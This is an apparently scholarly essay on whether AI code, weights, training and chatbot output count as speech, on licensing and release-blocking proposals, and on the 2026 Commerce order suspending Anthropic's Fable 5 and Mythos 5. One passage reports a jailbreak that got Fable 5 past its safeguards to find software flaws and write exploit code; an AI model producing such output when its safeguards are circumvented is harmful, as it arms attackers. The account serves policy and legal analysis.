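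One objection to AI licensing is that code is speech. Programmers write in languages that other programmers can read, so a law against publishing a program looks like a law against publishing a text. If that is right, requiring a licence to publish a program is a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it takes place. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

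AI developers publish source code, publish model weights, train models, and show people what the models produce, and a court might treat each of these activities differently. Judges have ruled on source code since the 1990s and on chatbot output since 2025. None appears to have decided whether publishing weights or training a model is speech.

### The encryption cases

Source code is a program written in a language that trained people can read, such as C. Before a computer can run it, another program must translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros.

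As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code fills less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it. Later Commerce Department rules treated posting such a program on the internet as exporting it. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to mock the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a related mathematical tool. He showed how easily a hash function could be turned into an encryption program.

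In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to censor speech. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was mainly a tool, and that most people who wanted it had no interest in reading it.

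The court withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, in an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot, as the Third Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but told him an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that only musicians can read. But it did not strike down the export rules. The government had just amended them, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new version.

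The third case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The defendant had posted its source code and object code online, which a federal copyright law prohibited. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can merit First Amendment protection but ruled against him.

Lawyers often cite these cases to show that code is speech, but none of them resulted in a still-valid appeals court ruling that struck down a restriction on code.

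### Rules aimed at what code does

Corley lost because the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a government restricts speech because of its content. If the government has another aim and restricts speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, a weaker test under which the rule must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit used the weaker test because the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, regardless of what the code might teach a reader.

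The Sixth Circuit chose the same test for encryption. The test would have required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them. The court also accepted that national security can outweigh free speech.

Under this test, much depends on why a government wants to restrict a model. If an agency fears that a model could break into hospital computers by itself, it can argue that its rule targets what the model does. It would still need evidence of the danger, but it wouldn't have to prove that no milder rule would work. If the agency fears that the model will give people instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer can reply that the rule targets information and ask for strict scrutiny. A law that covers both dangers might face both levels of scrutiny.

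The Third Circuit went further in February 2026, holding that some code falls outside the First Amendment entirely. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The court reconsidered the three earlier cases and rejected the theory that all code is presumptively protected. Anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. Showing that the code could teach something is not enough, because robbing a bank also teaches people how to rob one.

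Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys, if anything. The plaintiffs lost because they had not supplied these facts about their files and had declined a chance to add them. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances because the court accepted that code can be speech.

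*Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case. In their petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) ask whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October, which means at least one justice wanted to hear the state's side.

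### Weights and training

Model weights look more like object code than source code. Nobody writes them line by line or reads them as text, and most people who download them want to run the model. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code in *Bernstein*, but the Second Circuit presumed in *Corley* that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer communicates it to another.

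Under the Third Circuit's approach, a laboratory that publishes weights so that other researchers can study how the model works has a fairly good claim to be communicating, and a stronger one than a company that sends weights to customers who will only run them. This complicates a law on open publication, because researchers and people who only want to run the model download the same file.

Training is further from traditional speech, since a training run communicates nothing to anyone. A developer can answer that she chooses the data and decides how the model should respond, much as an editor shapes a magazine. At a congressional briefing transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to create AI systems is expressive, but rejected the view that everything is speech. That seems right, but a court would still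 have to decide whether a law restricts a developer's choices about what a model should say or only how much computation she may use.

### Chatbot output

The rulings on output come mostly from lawsuits over harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The case was still at an early stage, and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

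That same month, another judge treated ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's words. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because Walters was a public figure and could not show that the company had been negligent or acted with "actual malice". The actual-malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so the ruling makes most sense if the output was speech, though the judge did not have to say so.

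In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The output may still be speech, because people can also sue newspapers for defamation. In a harder case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

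Those plaintiffs want compensation for harm that has already happened. A law that bans a tool because of what it produces is closer to AI licensing. In July 2026, xAI sued to block such a law, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. *strict scrutiny*, by Masnick and Gellis, includes a commentary that condemns these tools but calls the ban far too broad.

FIRE, a free-speech group, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) both criticised Judge Conway's ruling. The best argument on their side is that protecting output protects readers. Without that protection, a government could forbid chatbots to contradict its views on gender or marriage, a danger described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise thinks it better to treat output as speech than to let the government decide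 what answers AI may give. This argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on chatbots having rights. But it gives much less support to a company that wants to train the next model without a permit than to people who want to read a model's answers.

### Films and newspaper boxes

If a court decides that some AI activity is speech, a developer could object that the government should not restrict it at all, or that an official has too much discretion over who may do it. US judges have long treated these as separate objections.

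In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Baltimore man who had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but the Court found fault with the approval process. The censors had no deadline, and if they refused a film, its exhibitor had to go to court and prove them wrong. In one case this had taken six months. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported appeal, but few exhibitors would go to so much trouble over one film.

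The Court let states continue to review films in advance, but required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. He must either grant the licence or go to court himself within a short, fixed time. The court must then decide promptly.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed with the result but rejected every form of film censorship, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". Better procedures would not have satisfied him, just as they would not satisfy libertarian objectors, but he was defending speech rather than a general right to use one's property.

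The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) deals more directly with discretion. The mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, could decide which newspapers might put coin-operated boxes on city property. He had to give reasons for refusing a permit, but he could simply say that it was "not in the public interest". The Plain Dealer sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three.

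Justice Brennan, for the majority, gave two reasons for allowing such a challenge. The first was that an official's unlimited discretion intimidates people "even if the discretion and power are never actually abused". A newspaper that needs a new permit every year may endorse the mayor, or stop criticising him, even if the mayor does nothing that a court could review. The second was that if the mayor does refuse a permit to punish a critic, this is hard to prove, because without criteria the mayor can always invent a respectable reason.

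The Court refused the city's request to presume that its mayor would act in good faith. Republicans refuse the same presumption when they say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. But Brennan worried about self-censorship and hidden abuse, which Carter's measure of freedom can also take into account. Pettit, by contrast, would object to the mayor's power even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

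The dissenting justices argued that if a city may ban newspaper boxes altogether, it may also license them however it likes. Brennan rejected this argument by comparing two cases about trucks with loudspeakers. In 1948 the Court struck down a rule that let a police chief decide who could use loudspeakers. Seven months later it allowed another city to ban the trucks for everyone. A libertarian may find this backwards, since the ban stops more people, but it fits the republican view of a moratorium.

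### What Bernstein rested on

*Bernstein* has at least as much in common with these cases as with the slogan that code is speech. Under the export rules, officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had ninety days, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision.

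The Ninth Circuit struck down the rules because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman*. The First Amendment applied only because the court treated the code as speech. But the court emphasised that its holding was narrow, said that much software is surely not expressive, and left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. In a footnote it added that a right to go to court would probably have been useless, because the rules set no limits for a judge to enforce.

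The court also quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors complained, much as a republican would, that they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". They therefore had good reason to keep their criticisms to themselves.

Parts of the opinion support the broader slogan. The judges remarked that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment", and that weaker encryption would reduce everyone's privacy. But they made these comments after stating their holding and did not rely on them. *Bernstein* has also been withdrawn, and the licence it addressed was very different from an AI licence with clear criteria and prompt review by a court.

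### Two licences for publishing weights

Suppose Congress forbids companies to publish the weights of a frontier model without a licence, and a court holds that publishing them is speech.

Under one version of the law, the agency must approve, within thirty days, any model that passes a published test. The test checks whether the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If the agency refuses, it must give reasons, and a court must decide within another thirty days. Under the other version, the head of the agency may refuse any release he considers contrary to the national interest, with no deadline and no appeal.

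The discretionary licence would almost certainly fail under *Lakewood* and *Freedman*, and a developer could challenge it without applying first. The government's best defence would be a national security exception. But under the standard that the Ninth Circuit quoted, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That would be hard to show for every frontier model, including those that nobody has built yet.

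A licence with a published test should survive the objection about discretion, but it might lack one of the safeguards in *Freedman*, because it makes the developer go to court and *Freedman* required the censor to. Justices have since disagreed about whether that requirement applies to every licence. In a 1990 case, three of them would have dropped it where applicants have enough at stake to sue. A company that has spent $500 million on a model plainly has enough at stake. A student with a small model might not, but a law limited to frontier models wouldn't apply to her.

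The developer could still object to the restriction itself. The agency would say the test targets a dangerous capability, and she would say it targets information. If she persuaded the court to apply strict scrutiny, the agency would have to show that no less restrictive measure, such as a law against making nerve agents, would work. Its best answer would be that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Even if the court upheld the licence, a libertarian could still reject it, as Justice Douglas rejected film censorship, but a republican would not have to reject it.

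### When the licence does not concern speech

If publishing weights is not speech, neither version of the licence violates these rules. Justice White's dissent in *Lakewood* describes how the Court treats ordinary business licences. In 1905 the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold milk in New York City without a permit. He argued that the board could refuse permits arbitrarily, but the Court would not presume that the board would abuse its power. In a later case it said that an applicant who fears a refusal "should apply and see what happens". So for most trades the Court presumes that officials will act in good faith, which it refused to presume of Lakewood's mayor, and a business owner normally has to wait until an official treats him unfairly before he can challenge the licensing rule.

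A licence for training could fall on either side of this line. Brennan said that the law must have a close enough connection with expression to create a real risk of censorship. Building permits normally don't, even though an official might occasionally use one to stop an unpopular newspaper from building a printing plant. A permit for any large data centre, whether for a bank or an AI company, is much like a building permit. But Brennan also called the licensing of printers the classic form of censorship. A licence that companies need only for training language models is closer to that, especially if they have to apply again for each new model. The official could then consider the earlier models' output about him before deciding whether to license the next one.

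Even where the doctrine applies, it gives republicans less than they want. *Lakewood* and *Freedman* don't require that the people subject to a licence have any say in its criteria. Like Montana's Act, they also give no legal claim to someone who thinks an agency has been too lenient.

Like the Act, the First Amendment binds only governments, so it gives a developer no claim against a cloud company that cuts her off because its chief executive dislikes her opinions.

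## Licences, release orders and other rules on AI models

Free-speech law protects only part of what AI developers do. For the rest, their position depends on the rules that legislatures and agencies write, some of which give officials far more discretion than others. State transparency laws give officials little discretion, while the order the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026 let them decide nearly everything.

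### State transparency laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois enacted its law in July; it requires third-party audits, and its disclosure duties begin in January 2027, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026).

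SB 53 does not require developers to get official approval for a model. Each developer writes its own framework, so the attorney general mostly enforces promises that the company chose to make. This limits officials' discretion, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

A libertarian still objects to a duty to report, because the state fines a company for not reporting something it has a right to do. The wrong is small, since the company may train and release what it likes. A follower of Nozick might even accept the duty if frontier training is so dangerous that developers owe others some proof that their methods are reliable, as Nozick thinks private punishers do.

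Republicans have no objection in principle to disclosure requirements and some reason to approve of them, because they help the public keep watch on powerful companies. An attorney general still has some discretion over whom to sue. But he has to prove the violation in court, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so he could hardly use it to scare a company out of speaking on politics.

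An audit rule gives the auditor a licensing power if a developer can't release a model until the auditor approves it. A republican will then ask who chooses the auditors and who can overrule them. If the auditor only reports what it finds, the developer can publish a reply and still release the model.

California may go beyond transparency rules. In September Governor Newsom ordered officials to explore an AI kill switch, according to Mills. The republican and libertarian objections would both apply much more strongly to a kill switch than to SB 53, and the republican objection would depend on who could use the switch and on what grounds.

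### A moratorium set by statute

If Congress imposed a two-year ban on training models with more than 10²⁷ operations, officials would only have to decide whether someone had broken it, which they could check by measuring computation.

This limit is among the worst possible rules for a libertarian, because it stops careful developers along with reckless ones and exempts no one who shows that their run is harmless. A libertarian could accept it only if every run above the limit threatened other people gravely enough to justify force. Republicans can accept it much more easily, because it treats all developers alike and expires unless elected legislators renew it.

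The republican verdict on a ban depends on its wording, though. A ban on "superintelligence", or on AI systems that develop their own successors, sets no numerical threshold. Someone has to decide how much help from AI a research team may use before its work becomes illegal, and until a court settles the matter, that person can threaten some laboratories and leave others alone. The end date matters too, because if a moratorium lasts "until the technology is safe", whoever certifies its safety has much the same power as the head of a licensing agency.

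A draft bill now before House members would give this kind of decision to officials. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan in November, and the sponsors have since circulated a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. It would let CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI models, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what companies put into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

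Whether Congress or CAISI imposes the ban matters little to a libertarian but a great deal to a republican. If CAISI set one limit for all companies after public consultation, its power would resemble the Federal Reserve's power over interest rates. But if it could set a different limit for each company, it could slow one laboratory down while a rival caught up. Pettit calls this kind of power discriminatory and would leave officials very little of it.

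### A licence with criteria and an appeal

Another new bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would evaluate the models.

The libertarian objection applies however good the procedure is. It is a little weaker against requiring a licence for release than against requiring one for training, because a release exposes strangers to whatever the model can do, whereas a training run usually affects nobody outside the company. But requiring a licence for release also stops a developer from dealing with willing customers. A libertarian could accept the requirement for a narrow class of models that are nearly all dangerous, in the way that many accept restrictions on private stocks of nerve gas.

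A republican can accept a licence that passes the checklist for non-arbitrary regulation, but the checklist doesn't cover what happens after approval. If the statute lists the few grounds on which the agency can revoke a licence, the licence protects its holder, who can criticise the agency's director the day after getting it. If the director can revoke it at will, the holder is no safer than while waiting for approval.

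Outside evaluators reduce the government's discretion but don't eliminate it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the official who licensed the evaluators could also make rules, though only after public notice and comment, and Representative Trahan's office described this power as narrow. An evaluator that fears for its own licence may still fail a model because officials want it to fail. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators also face pressure to pass models, which gives people whom a dangerous model could harm reason to complain.

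### Powers to block a release

Several proposals would let officials stop a model that they judge dangerous. They differ in who would test it.

| Proposal | Who tests models | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided in September | Block the release of certain models judged unsafe |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Demand full access to the most powerful models before release |
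| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block releases, limit the pace of development and issue emergency orders to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval that a release requires |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

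The Senate draft would also give AI developers a duty of care, a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, Stan reports, but the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have and had published no text.

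A libertarian should prefer a state power to block models over a licensing requirement. Under a blocking power, developers may act unless the state stops them, and the state has to act against one model at a time, presumably because it has found something wrong with it. This is closer to the libertarian limit on force, but whether it stays within that limit depends on what "unsafe" means. It could mean that a model could kill many people by itself, which a follower of Nozick could accept as a ground for blocking it, or only that criminals might misuse the model.

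Republicans may well rank the two rules the other way round, and object more to a power to block models than to licensing. A licensing agency has to decide every application, so a developer who is refused can compare her model with the ones that passed. An official with a power to block can ignore nine models and stop the tenth without explaining why he ignored the nine. Republicans can accept a blocking power only if the statute defines what makes a model unsafe and officials have to test all comparable models against the same standard. The revised FRONTIER Act includes a power to block without binding safety standards, so it needs a close reading to see whether other parts of the text confine that power.

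The right to go to court helps developers, but how much depends on details that the Senate negotiators had yet to settle. A judge who can ask only whether the secretary sincerely believed the model was unsafe will almost never overturn a decision. It also matters whether the model stays blocked during the case, because after a year of litigation it may be obsolete even if its developer wins.

The timing of the SAFE AI Act raises a similar problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. They object that 18 months is too slow, given the pace of AI. A republican would add that officials would get their most discretionary power a year or more before the standards that might restrain it. Libertarians should like another part of the bill, which makes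 developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

None of these proposals is law. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The three newest bills had appeared, or reappeared in revised form, by early December. By then the government had already used a blocking power of its own.

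### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organisations, for defending their computer systems. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

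Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence for something. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

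The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration first asked the company to fix a fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Reuters' source said officials contacted Anthropic that same Friday. If both accounts are right, the company had less than a day's warning.

They also disagree about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's account, in which the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick gave the broader reason that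 military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but others can easily repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

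The government's case doesn't depend entirely on that one jailbreak. Officials may have known things about foreign intelligence services that they could not publish, and a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to an attacker from the first day. If a hostile army was about to use Mythos 5 against American hospitals, few people would want the Commerce Department to spend three months consulting the public. This supports acting quickly and keeping some of the evidence secret, but it is a poor reason for not telling Anthropic what was wrong, because the company had to fix it. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models, and Rozenshtein notes that the company may have needed some of those researchers for the repair.

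Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria he had applied, whether other companies' models had the same capability, who would decide when access could return, and what Anthropic would have to do to get it back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). These are nearly the same questions a republican would ask, and that members of Congress had to ask them suggests that the answers were not public.

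On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list "at any time".

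On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests from programmers. It had also promised designated government partners earlier access to future models, a significant amount of compute for government testing, and advance copies of its threat reports. No US law requires developers in general to get approval, but Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

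In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters. The department could therefore cut off every foreign user without the review that a licence application for any one of them would go through. Kessler said that the government had made its own assessment of the models and had not acted because of a phone call.

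### The disputed legal basis

The department had sent many such letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, and the order seems to exceed the limits of both. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also covered a Canadian programmer and a French schoolteacher, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging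 technology essential to national security. The four House members read the Act as requiring an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies such a technology, and they asked whether the department had followed it. The department might answer that an interim control can come before that process.

It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if it "releases" the technology. People who use Fable 5 type questions and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, which stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. The department has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

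The government's best reply is that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because a rival can send the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing access to a model with access to object code. A skilled person can, with effort, recover source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that calling ordinary use of a model a release is "a considerable stretch".

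Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks its authority is plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition. But this would justify controlling particular answers more easily than banning all foreign use. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard's view seems stronger for the order as Lutnick wrote it.

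### The lawsuit and the limits on courts

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The American company makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. It said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the export statute allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint). A week later, the order was no longer in force. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have followed by early December 2026.

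Legion also faced limits on judicial review, whatever the meaning of "export". Someone who thinks a federal agency has broken the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from that review, and from the usual requirement to consult the public before making rules. Courts can still hear constitutional claims, including a claim that a licence is an unlawful prior restraint on speech. They can also hear a claim that an official acted wholly outside the statute. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling against a Chinese textile company, held that such a claim succeeds only if the official's error is extreme.

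So a judge might agree with the *Harvard Law Review* that the department's reading is a stretch and still leave the order in place, because a stretch isn't always an extreme error. This is a serious defect from a republican point of view, because officials have a lot of room to do as they like if courts can overturn only their outrageous decisions.

The withdrawal caused another difficulty, because courts don't normally decide disputes that have ended. They make an exception when a defendant has stopped the disputed conduct but could resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and said that, based on what it then knew, it would not put him back. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't treat him the same way again. Legion could make a similar argument and cite Lutnick's letter of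 26 June. The exception partly resembles the republican view in treating a power that somebody could easily use again as a continuing grievance, but courts also consider how likely that is, as Carter would.

### After access returned

For a libertarian, the government wronged many people on 12 June by stopping Anthropic from serving willing customers. Those customers, who by Anthropic's count numbered in the hundreds of millions, could no longer use something they had paid for or had permission to use. A libertarian who believed the government's account of the danger might excuse this as defence against hostile armies, but that would hardly justify cutting off French schoolteachers. The wrong largely ended on 1 July, when people could use Fable 5 again.

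Even on this view, two problems remain. The government has not compensated people like Legion for about eighteen days of lost business. Anthropic also made its promises about testing, compute and early access while the order was in force or just after it ended. If it made them only because of the order, a libertarian should regard them much as he would a contract signed at gunpoint. But Anthropic described them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and it had supported government testing long before June, so it is hard to know how much the order changed.

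For a republican, lifting the controls did not solve the main problem. Before 12 June, the commerce secretary could send such a letter to any AI company, or at least could send one and get his way before a court stopped him. He could still do so after 30 June, because Congress had not changed the statute, no court had narrowed it, and the department had published no criteria for the next case. The only change was that everybody now knew about the power. Carter's measure would also count the danger of another letter, but only in proportion to how likely one is.

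The secretary does not have complete impunity. He answers to an elected president, members of both parties questioned his department, and Congress could amend the export law at any time. The administration also had a reason to settle, because a long ban might have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. These checks make him much less like Pettit's slave-owner. But none of them gave Anthropic anything to invoke on the night of 12 June, and all of them protect a large, famous company better than they would a small one.

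Foreign users had even less protection. They couldn't vote for anyone who controlled the department, and European officials complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington. On the republican view that people must share in controlling any power they live under, these users have a stronger complaint than the American company does, although Pettit's theory deals more with citizens and their own state than with foreigners who rent software from that state's companies.

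The order passes Pettit's tough-luck test if Anthropic could reasonably have put it down to bad luck. Anthropic had grounds for suspicion. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. But the complaint came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic with little reason to invent a problem. Officials also worked with Anthropic daily and lifted the controls in under three weeks. Two weeks after the order, they got OpenAI to restrict its new model too. The evidence does not prove a vendetta, but a company should not have to study a minister's motives to find out why it can't sell its product.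 Published criteria and an appeal would have given Anthropic a better way to judge the order.

A legislature could remove much of this problem and still let the government act fast. Federal judges already issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, but these normally last no more than 14 days unless the judge extends them. A similar law could let the commerce secretary stop a model for 14 days if he gave the developer his reasons in confidence, and require a judge's approval after that. Following the order of 12 June, the secretary would have had until 26 June to show a judge the evidence or let Fable 5 return. A libertarian might still object to the first 14 days, but for a republican this would be a large improvement, provided that the secretary could not restart the period by sending a new letter.

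### Whether cooperation is voluntary

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which many people took as a promise that there would be no licensing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The NSA director decides which models count, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

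The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing or preclearance requirement. Agencies therefore can't use that section as authority for a licence, but the sentence doesn't forbid them to use another law, although news reports often say that the order rules out mandatory licensing. A later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and another states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. When Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days later, he relied on the export statute, which was consistent with the order's text, whatever developers had thought it meant.

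A developer that ignores the voluntary framework breaks no law but still risks a penalty. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order.

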